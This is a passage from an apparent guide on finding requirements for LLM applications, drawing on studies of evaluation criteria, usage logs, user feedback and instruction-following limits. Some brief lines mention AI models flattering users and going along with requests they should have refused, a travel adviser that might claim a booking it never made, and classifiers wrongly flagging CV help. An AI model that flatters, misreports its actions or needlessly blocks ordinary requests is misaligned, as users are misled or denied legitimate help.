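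Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants started with the rule that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns.

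Hashtags caused similar trouble. If a tweet contained "#Nike", the model sometimes listed "Nike" without the symbol. One participant hadn't considered whether that was acceptable and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another wanted Nike left out altogether, and a third wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave these two the same check, which only looked for the symbol, so it matched what only one of them wanted.

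Shankar and colleagues named this change in standards "criteria drift". They describe a circular problem: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The two participants who graded first were glad they had, and one said it had revealed "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". A participant who hadn't graded first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before doing anything else.

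Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before looking at outputs. They also doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, and point out that teachers revise their marking schemes as they see more students' mistakes. The first claim seems right for at least some criteria, but a 40-minute session can't show whether criteria would settle with more time. The participants were working with somebody else's prompt, for a product none of them had to ship, so their criteria may have changed partly because they were getting to know the task. A travel agent with 20 years of experience would probably start with firmer criteria.

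When criteria drift, a new criterion may be a requirement that nobody had thought of, but a relaxed one may only mean that the reader has got used to what the model does. If the trip adviser keeps leaving out travel times, a tired reader might decide that users can look those up themselves. The travellers' need hasn't changed, so it's worth recording the reason whenever a criterion is relaxed.

One participant had the opposite problem and twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. When a criterion changes, the reader should mark the earlier outputs again, as some participants did.

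### Chosen criteria against automatic ones

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates both criteria and checks without asking anyone which criteria matter. One task was to extract facts from 84 transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients without revealing who the patient was. The other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers marked every output as good or bad, which allowed them to calculate two rates for each set of checks:

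coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check / all good outputs

A good set of checks has high coverage and a low false failure rate.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

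On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs, while SPADE's nine checks caught 24. Each set also rejected about 20 of the 51 good outputs. On the medical transcripts, the two systems tied, and both missed two-thirds of the bad outputs.

The product result somewhat supports having people choose the criteria. SPADE used some of its checks on things the researchers hadn't asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical summaries. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and ordinary developers might have chosen worse ones. Two of the researchers had also decided which outputs were bad, so the criteria were likely to match those judgments.

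Some of EvalGen's advantage over SPADE also came from better checks rather than better criteria. Both systems checked product descriptions for negative remarks, but SPADE generated a program that looked for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used a language model to judge whether the description was positive throughout. The comparison is therefore better evidence about detecting failures than about discovering what users need.

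### What experts, users and models notice

The participants in the EvalGen study were all developers. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) studies how criteria depend on who writes them. Its participants were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, recruited as experts, and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked through three requests, such as advice on breakfast cereal or a hint for solving an equation. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then read three outputs from different models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the same task.

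The experts contributed professional knowledge that wasn't in the request. One dietitian required any recommended cereal to contain less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. A teacher wanted an explanation of quadratic equations to include the standard form. Experts also thought about the person making the request, and dietitians often wanted the model to ask about that person's eating history and preferences before giving advice.

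Lay users cared more about whether they could use the answer. They asked for clear headings, plain language, food they could afford and a short introduction before the formula. Some of their criteria concerned how people like to learn, such as having a tutor guide the student towards the right answer instead of pointing out the error immediately.

The models' criteria mostly restated the request. For a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, one model's criterion was that the response should offer clear dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease. After reading the outputs, the models added criteria that described what the outputs already contained and none about what was missing or wrong. When an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion to rule them out, but the models did not.

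Sometimes the models' requirements were the opposite of the experts'. After reading the outputs, one model generated a requirement to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. Teachers wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try the next one, but a model generated a requirement to hint at all the remaining steps.

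The average number of criteria on a few nutrition topics shows how the groups differed before and after they read the outputs:

| Topic of the criteria | Experts: before, after | Lay users: before, after | Models: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, 4.2 | 5.4, 2.4 | 10.0, 6.4 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| Understandable output | 0, 4.2 | 0.6, 1.8 | 1.2, 0.4 |
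| Visual formatting | 0, 1.4 | 1.8, 1.6 | 0.4, 0.2 |

The models generated no criteria about follow-up questions, and before reading any outputs, the dietitians gave none about whether people could understand the advice. This is a good reason not to leave the whole job to one expert, at least while the team is still looking for requirements.

The models did particularly badly, but they dated from 2024 and received a short, plain prompt. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting might have changed the results, and a current model told to look for omissions would probably do better. The human groups were also small, and nobody tested whether any group's criteria led to better products.

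### Discovering needs or copying the outputs

After the three groups read the outputs, their criteria became more alike. One output began by stating whether the cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then wrote that the verdict should come "right away". Outputs with headings and bullet points led experts and models to include that formatting in their criteria. Szymanski and colleagues therefore question whether criteria drift is always real. People may be discovering what they need, or they may be anchoring on what they see, much as a machine learning model can overfit its training examples and do badly on new ones.

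Everyone in the study who worked on a request read the same three outputs, so we can't tell whether different outputs would have led to different criteria. The study also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without outputs, and such a group might have come up with new criteria too. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that outputs may narrow people's attention, since experts wrote fewer new criteria on some topics after reading them. But the experts may have written fewer because they had already covered those topics. For example, a dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions would have no reason to repeat that criterion.

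A criterion that asks for something the outputs lacked is more likely to reflect a real need, because the reader can't have copied it from them. The outputs can still influence how the reader words it, though. The dietitian who saw recommendations for paleo and carb cycling wrote a criterion against exactly those two diets. An application could satisfy that criterion and still recommend the next fashionable diet. It would be better to ask the dietitian what is wrong with these diets and base the requirement on the answer.

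Criteria based on something good in the output are harder to judge but worth keeping. Error analysis looks for failures, so it can't reveal a requirement the prototype already meets, such as a visa reminder the model adds by default. A reader who also records what was useful may write "good that it mentioned the visa", which gives the team a requirement to preserve when the model changes. To check that the reader wasn't just anchored by the output, the team can show travellers the itinerary with and without the reminder.

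Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if time allows, review outputs afterwards. Husain and Shankar instead want people to read outputs first. The two recommendations address different risks. Experts who read first may forget what they would otherwise have asked for, and reviewers who work from a list may see only what's on it. A team can avoid both risks by having the expert spend ten minutes writing down what a good answer needs, put the list away, and then read the traces and take notes freely. Comparing the list with the notes afterwards shows what each one missed.

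### When every output makes the same mistake

Running the same request many times and looking for differences in the outputs is cheaper than asking an expert, but it misses a requirement when the model makes the same choice every time.

In a code generation example from *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, the task was to find the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests showed that the developer had wanted the largest whole number. All the programs used the same interpretation, so nothing in them suggested that another was possible.

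The researchers counted how often this happened with three models, running each task ten times. The models settled on a single wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of cases on beginners' programming tasks with details deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, compared with 10% to 16% on the original versions. More attempts helped only a little. For GPT-4.1 mini on the original tasks, going from ten to 25 attempts reduced the rate from 11.1% to 8.5%.

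They also simulated a tool that asks the user a question whenever the programs disagree. On ambiguous tasks, the questions raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original descriptions. For 23% of the ambiguous tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, it could only ask about differences between the programs. If the programs were all based on a misunderstanding of the task's purpose, the tool might ask how to handle an empty list instead of asking about the purpose.

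Some of these tasks were unfair tests. A person would also struggle to guess that "maximum value" excludes decimals, and a contradictory description has no single right reading. The results may also not carry over to travel advice, because itineraries vary more than short programs do. But that variety can make a shared omission harder to spot. If ten itineraries for China recommend ten different noodle shops and all leave out the visa, a reader comparing them will notice the different shops more easily than the missing visa.

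Running the request hundreds of times doesn't solve this. The researchers calculate that if about 300 programs all behave the same, the team can be 95% confident that the model chooses another reading less than 1% of the time. To learn whether the reading is right, the team needs a source other than the outputs, such as the expert's list or a traveller who has been to China.

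## Learning from pilots, usage logs and user feedback

Real users bring needs that nobody on the team knew to look for, but they may also come to harm if the application fails them. A team can let people use it in stages, which differ in what they reveal and in who bears the risk:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Who may come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that a person secretly operates | What people ask for, and what an expert adds unprompted | Participants, whom the team deceives |
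| Internal use | Confusing replies, and faults that take weeks to appear | Staff, who may not feel free to refuse |
| Silent run beside the existing process | Where the application and the people doing the job disagree | Nobody through bad advice, though the team handles customers' messages |
| Pilot | What people do with the replies, and what happens afterwards | Volunteers with real trips |
| Staged release | Rare circumstances and problems of scale | A growing number of customers, most of whom didn't volunteer |

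In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a person secretly operates the prototype. For example, a traveller types into what looks like a chatbot, and a travel agent in another room writes the replies. The agent will probably mention visa requirements without thinking about it, so the team should note everything the agent does that the draft prompt doesn't ask for. Afterwards, the team should tell participants about the deception and let them withdraw their conversations.

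Internal use suits products such as coding tools, which programmers can test on their own work. A travel company's employees are less typical of its customers, and may not notice that the visa reminder is missing because they would have checked the rules anyway.

In a silent run, the adviser answers every real request, but only the team sees its replies. A travel agent still answers the customer. If the agent mentions a visa and the adviser doesn't, the team finds the gap before anyone has relied on the adviser. The maritime help desk could have compared its system's replies with case handlers' replies this way. However, a silent run can't show how customers would have reacted to the adviser's replies.

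Pilots and staged releases can reveal problems, though a pilot is often too small to include rare ones. Suppose an LLM travel adviser gives dangerous advice on one trip in 500. A pilot with 300 travellers, each planning one trip, has only a 45% chance of including such a trip. If a staged release starts with 1% of 100,000 customers, about two people would get the dangerous advice at that stage, compared with 200 if everyone got access at once. This protects the other 198 only if the team hears about the first two and can switch the adviser off. A pilot can also miss seasonal problems, since one run in April won't include anyone travelling in the storm season.

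### From a log to a requirement

Real use produces far more traces than a team can read, so a model usually has to do the first round of reading:

1. Collect traces from people who have agreed to it. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, for instance, used only conversations from the opt-in programme of a large Chinese AI assistant.
2. Remove personal data but keep the circumstances that matter. The traveller's passport number can go. If the nationality goes too, nobody will be able to tell why the traveller needed a visa.
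3. Select which traces to study. A random sample shows what is common, while a search for repeated or corrected requests probably finds more problems.
4. Have a model summarise each trace by answering a question such as "What did the user have to ask for a second time?"
5. Cluster the summaries, so that similar ones end up together.
6. Read some full conversations from each cluster. Suppose 140 travellers in one cluster ask about suitcases. Their conversations show that they leave the hotel in the morning and fly home at night.
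7. Write the requirement: "If the flight leaves more than four hours after checkout, suggest somewhere to leave luggage."

If users have agreed to it, the team can also keep the traces and replay them with a new model later.

### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. A model first extracts facets from each conversation, such as the language or the task the user wanted done. Clio converts a summary of one facet of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the conversations into a chosen number of clusters, often thousands. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, writes a title and description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy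 that analysts can explore on a map. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations cost about $49 to process.

The choice of facet affects which conversations are grouped together. If the model summarises each conversation's topic, the travellers with suitcases may end up in separate clusters for Rome, Lisbon and Osaka. A team looking for requirements should therefore ask the model to summarise what went wrong or what was missing.

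To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out user requests. This matters more for finding requirements than for measuring what people talk about, because a traveller may ask about suitcases only at the end of a long exchange about museums. A test with 20 broad topics also can't show whether Clio would separate luggage storage from other questions about hotels.

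Clio protects privacy in four ways:

- The model leaves private details out of each conversation summary.
- Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
- The model leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions.
- Another check by a model removes any description that still contains them.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 conversations, using a five-point scale on which a score of 1 or 2 means that a text could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. These test results don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size.

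With that minimum, the results would leave out 30 wheelchair users who all ask about step-free ferries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent. Anthropic switches off the minimum size when it looks for misuse, and lets a few authorised employees trace the results to accounts. If its users give permission, a product team could have one or two people read the conversations in small clusters.

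Clio's clusters showed that Anthropic's classifiers for harmful conversations were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in a CV looked like an attempt to track someone. Evidently, one requirement for the classifiers was a rule for people who share their own details.

### Ratings, complaints and what users do next

Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a complaint, is fairly easy to interpret but rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used an internal coding chatbot over nine weeks. The programmers rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Asking for ratings more often may not help, since *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests make people less satisfied.

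Implicit signals are things users do for their own purposes, such as rephrasing a request, that may reveal dissatisfaction. Hong and colleagues counted six negative signals, explicit and implicit, in 40,000 sessions with the Chinese assistant. The last column gives some innocent explanations that a team would have to rule out:

| Signal | Count | What else it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | 10,337 | The user wants another version. |
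| Rephrases the request | 4,773 | The user has changed their mind. |
| Replies too quickly to have read the answer | 756 | The first line was enough. |
| Complains | 199 | The user is annoyed about something else. |
| Dismisses the answer | 187 | The user no longer needs it. |
| Presses "dislike" | 65 | The user pressed it by mistake. |

Implicit feedback is also common in public collections of conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read conversations of at least two turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users mostly wanted to compare models. Of 223 usable conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total. In 37 of these the user repeated or rephrased the request, in 24 the user asked for something missing, in 18 the user explained what was wrong, and in 13 the user said only that the answer was wrong.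 The other nine were positive. The 42 cases in which users explained the error or asked for what was missing are the most useful for finding requirements, because such feedback can come close to stating one, as when a traveller writes "No, we'll have a pushchair with us".

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied the same categories to WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. In 34 hand-labelled conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect feedback automatically across both collections, it found only 36% of it, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

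The tone of users' messages is another clue. Nam, Salawa and Chandra had a model label the tone of each message that followed a reply and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had ratings. The labels matched human judgment in 75% of the cases checked. Programmers often paste in error messages, which the model mislabeled as angry, so a second step separated these from the programmers' own words. Programmers with a more negative tone in the first month were slightly less likely to use the chatbot in the second, with a correlation of only 0.15.

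Even a perfect reading of users' messages would probably miss a lot of dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared users' messages with their own reports, 17.8% of which expressed dissatisfaction. Models that read the English messages scored at most 15 points above random guessing, on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%.

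Language models often miss users' dissatisfaction when they judge from the replies alone. Hong and colleagues showed 26 models equal numbers of replies that users had liked and disliked. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the liked replies but only 62% of the disliked ones, and every model leaned towards predicting that users liked the reply. Hong and colleagues also trained a model on real feedback, and it recognised 72% of the disliked replies. A team that uses a general-purpose model to find bad conversations should therefore also read some that the model didn't flag.

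*TRACE* (2026) combines several signals to decide which sessions need a closer look. Each signal *s* has a weight *wₛ*, and the detector assigns a confidence *pₛ* that the signal is present. The session's score is

*c* = maxₛ (*wₛ* × *pₛ*),

with weights of 1.0 for explicit signals, 0.8 for strong implicit ones and 0.5 for medium ones. The system investigates any session that scores at least 0.7 or contains an explicit signal. If it is 90% confident of a strong implicit signal, the score is 0.72, which is just enough. Medium signals can never reach 0.7, however many there are, because the formula takes the largest value instead of adding them up. *TRACE* also treats an abrupt end to the session as an explicit signal, which seems doubtful. A traveller who has just found the right train will also leave without saying goodbye.

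### Repeated prompts in a code editor

*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) shows how a team can get from one such signal to specific gaps. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 as *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*. It studies a feature in Google's internal code editor. A programmer selects some code and types a short instruction, such as "simplify this", and the model suggests an edit that the programmer can accept or reject.

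The researchers analysed a month of logs from early 2025. In about 7% of roughly 100,000 requests, the programmer sent exactly the same prompt again within ten minutes for almost the same lines. One prompt came up 13 times in a row. A programmer happy with an edit would have little reason to repeat the prompt, so the researchers took identical repeats as a sign of struggle.

To find out what the programmers had wanted, the researchers looked at the code 30 minutes after each repeated prompt, assuming the programmer had somehow solved the problem by then. This produced 496 candidates, and 107 remained after a manual check for unrelated changes. Another 52 examples came from programmers who had submitted the edit they wanted. After leaving out simple renaming and documentation requests, the researchers had 72 failed requests to analyse and 33 for testing.

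Gemini, Google's language model, received each prompt together with the code, the failed edit and the desired one. It explained what the prompt had left out and wrote a better version. For 43 of the 72 requests, the new prompt produced the desired edit, which suggests that missing information had caused many of the failures. Three researchers then sorted the omissions into five kinds. The travel examples are invented:

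| Missing from the prompt | Requests | Similar request to the trip adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name or value | 28 | "Find us a hotel", with no budget |
| How to make the change | 28 | "Get us to Florence", from someone who won't fly |
| The programmer's aim | 12 | "Make the plan better" |
| Background from the rest of the code | 11 | "Same as last year", when the adviser can't see last year's trip |
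| Where to make the change, or how much to change | 6 | "Make Tuesday cheaper", when only the dinner is too expensive |

Some requests had two kinds of omission, and five seemed to have none. Developers can't supply a user's budget in advance, but they can decide what should happen when it's missing. For example, they could require the trip adviser to ask for a budget or offer hotels at two prices.

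Nam and colleagues built AutoPrompter, a tool that uses the five categories to look for omissions in a prompt and tries to fill them in from the surrounding code. It produced the desired edit for nine of the 33 test requests, all of which had originally failed. The 27% improvement that the study reports is this share of failed requests, so it doesn't mean that 27% more of all edits would succeed. AutoPrompter reached only 37% even when it could see the desired edit, so its 27% was fairly close to what better prompts could achieve. But the test set was tiny, and 27% was the best result from three ways of choosing among the tool's suggestions. The test also included no requests that had worked the first time, so it didn't measure how often the tool would spoil a good prompt.

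Repeated prompts also reveal only the frustrated users who try again. After rejecting an edit, programmers most often started typing the code themselves, and those who do this may have different needs from those who retry.

### Requirements from app reviews

App reviews are another source, and one that teams can read before they have any users, by looking at competitors' products. Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *From Online User Feedback to Requirements*, tested how well five small models that can run on an ordinary computer turn reviews into requirements. They scored the classification tasks with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1:

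| Task | Average, depending on the prompt | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell feature requests, bug reports and other reviews apart | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Identify the quality concerned, such as usability | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.55 |

The models also wrote specifications from 90 reviews, and one of the researchers gave these specifications an average score of 3.1 out of 5. They did well on completeness and clarity but were wordy, and they sometimes included requirements that no review had mentioned. Invented requirements are a particular problem here because readers can mistake them for evidence of what users want. They would be easier to catch if the model had to quote a review for each requirement.

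These results are weak evidence about current models. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) extend the study in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*. They repeat the results and add tests of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but only on finding and explaining links between project documents. Stronger models would probably sort reviews better, though no model can recover a need that reviewers didn't mention.

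### People and harms that leave no trace

People who give up on an application soon drop out of its logs. Of 2,000 conversations with complaints that Hong and colleagues sampled, over 83% ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. Researchers may also exclude such people deliberately. The Google studies of the coding chatbot and the code editor both left out programmers who used the tool less than a typical user did, to avoid counting idle experiments. This is reasonable for studying regular use, but someone who stopped after trying the tool three times may have left because of a missing requirement. Short interviews with a few such people could be more useful than another thousand traces from satisfied regular users.

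Some people never appear in the logs. A blind traveller whose screen reader can't open the chat window leaves no conversations to cluster, and people who worry about privacy are less likely to join an opt-in programme. The team can compare its pilot users with the company's customers and recruit from the groups that are missing.

Users may also fail to notice that a reply has failed them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model detected failures in 63% of the conversations. The user showed no sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, while only 12% were clearly visible and the rest were mixed. The most common patterns were an abrupt exit, an answer to a slightly different question and a confident wrong answer.

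The 79% probably overstates how much users overlook. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so the log couldn't contain a reaction. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also checked the labels mainly by measuring how well two models agreed, which doesn't show that people would agree with either model. Even at 50%, a team that waits for complaints would miss a large share of the failures.

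When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so none could have objected to them.

In travel, the harm may come months after the conversation. A traveller might write "Perfect, thank you!" in May and be unable to board the plane in July. The conversation would look successful in the log, so the team should also ask travellers how the trip went and check refund claims against the original conversations.

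Approval can be misleading even when users know what they are getting. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Engagement can mislead too. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), choosing replies that were likely to keep the user talking led to more controversial and unfriendly messages. People also like agreement, so a traveller may be pleased to hear that 40 minutes is enough time to change planes even when it isn't. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025 with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

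An expert therefore needs to read some of the conversations that users liked. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests searching for phrases such as "I'll try that", which can show that a user is about to act on a reply. A travel agent who checks 50 conversations found this way has a good chance of spotting the short connection, which would reveal a requirement to state the minimum transfer time.

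## Choosing which requirements to keep and how to check them

After interviews, hazard analysis, reading traces and a pilot, a team may have a hundred or more candidate requirements. Some repeat each other, some conflict, and some are too vague to test. The team has to clean up the list and then decide which requirements to write into the prompt. Even an important requirement may not need to be in the prompt, because the model may already meet it without an instruction.

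### Merging and splitting

Software can find the most obvious duplicates. Yang and colleagues converted each candidate requirement into an embedding and dropped any whose cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.9, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. This left 38 candidates for the trip adviser, and later filtering reduced them to 20. But the final 20 still include three requirements that one good question about the user's interests could satisfy: asking users for details such as their interests, clarifying ambiguous preferences, and asking follow-up questions when users haven't given any preferences.

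To check whether two requirements are duplicates, the team can try to imagine a reply that meets one and breaks the other. If nobody can think of such a reply, the team can merge the two. This test also helps the team avoid merging requirements that only look alike. For example, "Mention visas for the destination" and "Mention visas for countries where the user changes planes" differ by a few words, but a reply can easily meet the first and break the second.

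Compound requirements are hard to score. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o that each requirement should test exactly one thing, yet their list has an item for being "friendly, casual, and enthusiastic about travel". If a reply is friendly but formal, two testers may score it differently, and the developer can't tell from a failing score what to change.

| Candidates | Problem | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
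| "Ask about interests"; "Clarify ambiguous preferences" | Overlap | If a missing detail would change the itinerary, ask for it. |
| "Warn about visas and weather" | Two conditions in one | One requirement for trips that cross a border, another for seasons of severe weather |
| "Keep replies under 150 words"; "Include every safety warning that applies" | Conflict | Keep the itinerary under 150 words, not counting safety warnings. |

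### Finding conflicts

The conflict between brevity and safety warnings is easy to miss because it depends on the trip. For a weekend in Lisbon, the adviser can usually include the warnings and stay within the 150-word limit. For a trek in Nepal during the monsoon, the warnings about altitude, landslides and insurance could take up all 150 words.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tests instructions in pairs to find conflicts. A model answers the same request several times with only two instructions in the prompt, and a program counts the replies that break at least one. The conflict score for a set of instructions is the sum of these counts over all pairs, divided by the number of instructions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten.

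Elder and colleagues conclude that conflict between instructions partly explains why models follow long lists less well. However, an instruction in a set of ten has nine partners instead of one, and 2.03 divided by nine is 0.23 per partner. The longer lists therefore had more pairs, but the typical pair was no harder to satisfy. The count also includes failures on instructions that the model can't follow even alone.

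A team should therefore test each requirement alone as well. Suppose that, with each requirement tested alone, the adviser stays under 150 words in 95% of replies and includes all the warnings in 90%. If the two requirements didn't interfere, it would meet both in about 86% of replies (0.95 × 0.90). Meeting both in only 50% would suggest a conflict. Twenty requirements make 190 pairs, so it's sensible to start with those that seem likely to conflict, such as a length limit and any requirement that adds text.

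Yang and colleagues had already tested prompts that stated different selections of requirements, so they could find conflicts without collecting new data. In 11.4% of pairs, accuracy on one requirement fell by more than 5% when the prompt also stated the other. Making a code explanation accessible to beginners, for instance, conflicted with describing how the code handles errors.

### Whose priorities count

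Conflicts between requirements often come from disagreements between people. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build LLM products, ten of whom had struggled to agree with colleagues on what their evaluation was for. One interviewee held a meeting to settle what the team meant by quality and found that designers, product managers and engineers were talking about different things. The team eventually chose "groundedness", which means that the answer is supported by the documents provided, because it was the measure people were "rejecting the least".

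Voting is a poor way to choose requirements, since the least controversial one may not be the most important. For the trip adviser, marketing staff may want short replies, lawyers may want every warning, and travellers may want only warnings about problems that could ruin their trip. The result would depend on who came to the meeting, and the travellers probably wouldn't be there.

It helps to decide separately which requirements to keep and which should prevail when two conflict. One person's support can be enough to keep a requirement on the list, as it was for Yang and colleagues, because keeping it there takes little effort. When two requirements conflict, one named person should decide between them and write down why, giving more weight to whoever would suffer the worse loss. For example, a traveller who walks into a landslide area loses much more than one who has to read three extra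 sentences. The severity ratings from a hazard analysis are useful for comparing such losses.

### The cost of stating everything

Yang and colleagues found that putting a whole list of requirements into the prompt works badly. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 stated together, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell far more for some requirements than for others. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, although that requirement had no obvious conflict with the others.

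Both models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on long lists but still miss some items. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations with instructions about things like tone and audience. The models met 90.6% of individual instructions, but the share of conversations in which they met every instruction was lower, from 53.0% to 76.5% depending on the model. On average, that share fell from 75.7% with one to three instructions to 28.3% with 15 to 20.

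Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested longer lists of simpler rules, such as words to include or avoid in an essay. The share of replies that broke no rule fell quickly:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Such a fall could happen because a longer list gives the model more chances to miss something, because the rules interfere with each other, or both. If the rules were equally hard and didn't interfere, doubling their number would square the share of perfect replies. Sonnet 5's share would then fall from 75% at 20 rules to 56% at 40, but it actually fell to 24%. The extra rules were also the easier kind, so interference seems likely.

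Xu and colleagues found little interference between instructions, since models met 84% to 93% of individual instructions regardless of the list's length. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found that success on individual instructions stayed relatively stable. But Xu and colleagues kept only tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 had met every instruction at least once in up to eight attempts. This would have removed most sets with serious conflicts, which a product team's list may still contain.

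Changing the prompt's layout is unlikely to solve the problem. Eliav found no format that reliably helped, and moving the rules from the system message to the user's message helped two models but hurt two others. *AGENTIF* (2025) suggests splitting a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. For example, the trip adviser could write the itinerary in one step and add warnings in another.

Some requirements can be met without the model. If the application has no booking tool, the adviser can't make a booking, although it might still write that it made one. If the user has entered a home country and a destination, ordinary software can add a visa reminder whenever the two differ.

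### Searching for the best set to state

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out automatically which requirements a prompt should state. Their Bayesian optimiser represents a prompt as a list of zeros and ones, *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *a*ᵢ(*r*) be the share of outputs that meet requirement *i* under that prompt. The optimiser looks for the *r* with the highest average,

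*f*(*r*) = (*a*₁(*r*) + … + *a*ₙ(*r*)) / *n*.

The average covers every requirement, including those the prompt leaves out. These invented figures for three requirements show why that matters:

| The prompt states | Friendly tone | Visa reminder | Weather warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 40% | 34% | 57% |
| All three | 98% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| Visa and weather | 97% | 93% | 92% | 94% |

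The model is friendly anyway, so removing the instruction about tone costs almost nothing and leaves it more likely to follow the other two.

With 19 requirements, there are 524,288 possible sets, far too many to test. The optimiser tries a few, divides them into better and worse ones, and estimates which requirements tend to appear in each group. It then tries a new set that resembles the better ones, and repeats this a few times.

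Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, starting from prompts that stated 19 requirements. They also tried an optimiser that rewrites the prompt, using the average accuracy over all requirements as its score:

| Task | Original prompt | Bayesian optimiser | Rewriting optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 75.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Trip adviser | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

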